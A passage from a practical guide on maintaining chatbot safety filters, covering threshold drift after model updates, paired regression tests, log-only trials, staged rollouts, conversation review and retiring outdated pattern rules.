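A supplier may update the generative model or the guard model, and the old threshold may no longer suit the new version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in detectors that read a language model's internal activity. Teams should stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and run the full test plan before moving to a new one.

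### Trying out a change

Each mistake the team fixes should become a regression test, which checks that the mistake hasn't come back. These tests work best in pairs. After changing a rule that blocked *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a developer should check that the title now gets through and that "I'm going to kill you" is still blocked. The Stanford team introduced tests of the bot's main functions after finding that a change in one part often broke another. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so tests that involve one should run several times and require a certain share of passes.

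Regression tests cover only mistakes the team already knows about. To find new ones, the team can run a new rule on live traffic in log-only mode, where the software records what the rule would have flagged but doesn't act on it. The existing guard stays in place, so users are no less safe during the trial. If the rule flags one turn in 1,000, a trial of 100,000 turns gives the team 100 flags to read. AI in Testing Daily recommends reviewing flags on users' messages separately from flags on the chatbot's replies, because the two may need different thresholds.

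A log-only trial can't show how users respond to a new reply, since nobody receives it, so the team has to give the new version to some users. The Stanford team had relied on its own members to test new versions, but they missed too many bugs as the bot grew more complex. The team then began sending part of its traffic, usually 10% to 50%, to the new version first. A guard that blocks messages should probably start nearer 1%, at least until someone has read the first few hundred conversations.

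The Stanford team also had one member read conversations each week and report problems to the others. The job rotated, so everyone regularly saw how the bot behaved with real users. The team's software could rerun a bad conversation with the current code to check whether a fix had worked.

### Retiring dead rules

Pattern layers tend to grow, because adding a rule after a complaint is easy and deleting one feels risky. But as slang changes, old rules can start to catch harmless messages. A word that was mostly an insult when someone wrote the rule may now be the name of a game. Xu and colleagues call the detection of abusive content "a moving target" for similar reasons.

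Deleting a rule is less risky if the team knows why it exists and what it still does. Each rule should have a note with its author, date and reason, and the log should show how often it fires, how often it is right, and how often it catches something that no other check does. The last figure is the most useful, because a rule may fire 500 times a month with perfect precision and still be unnecessary if the classifier flags the same 500 messages. The team may still want to keep such a rule if it means they don't have to run the classifier on those messages.

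The team can switch a doubtful rule to log-only mode for a month before deleting it. If its flags were mostly wrong, or the other checks also caught everything it flagged, the team can delete it. They should keep its regression tests, since the remaining checks now have to handle those messages. A rule for something rare and serious, such as a leaked access key, is worth keeping even if it hasn't matched anything for a year.
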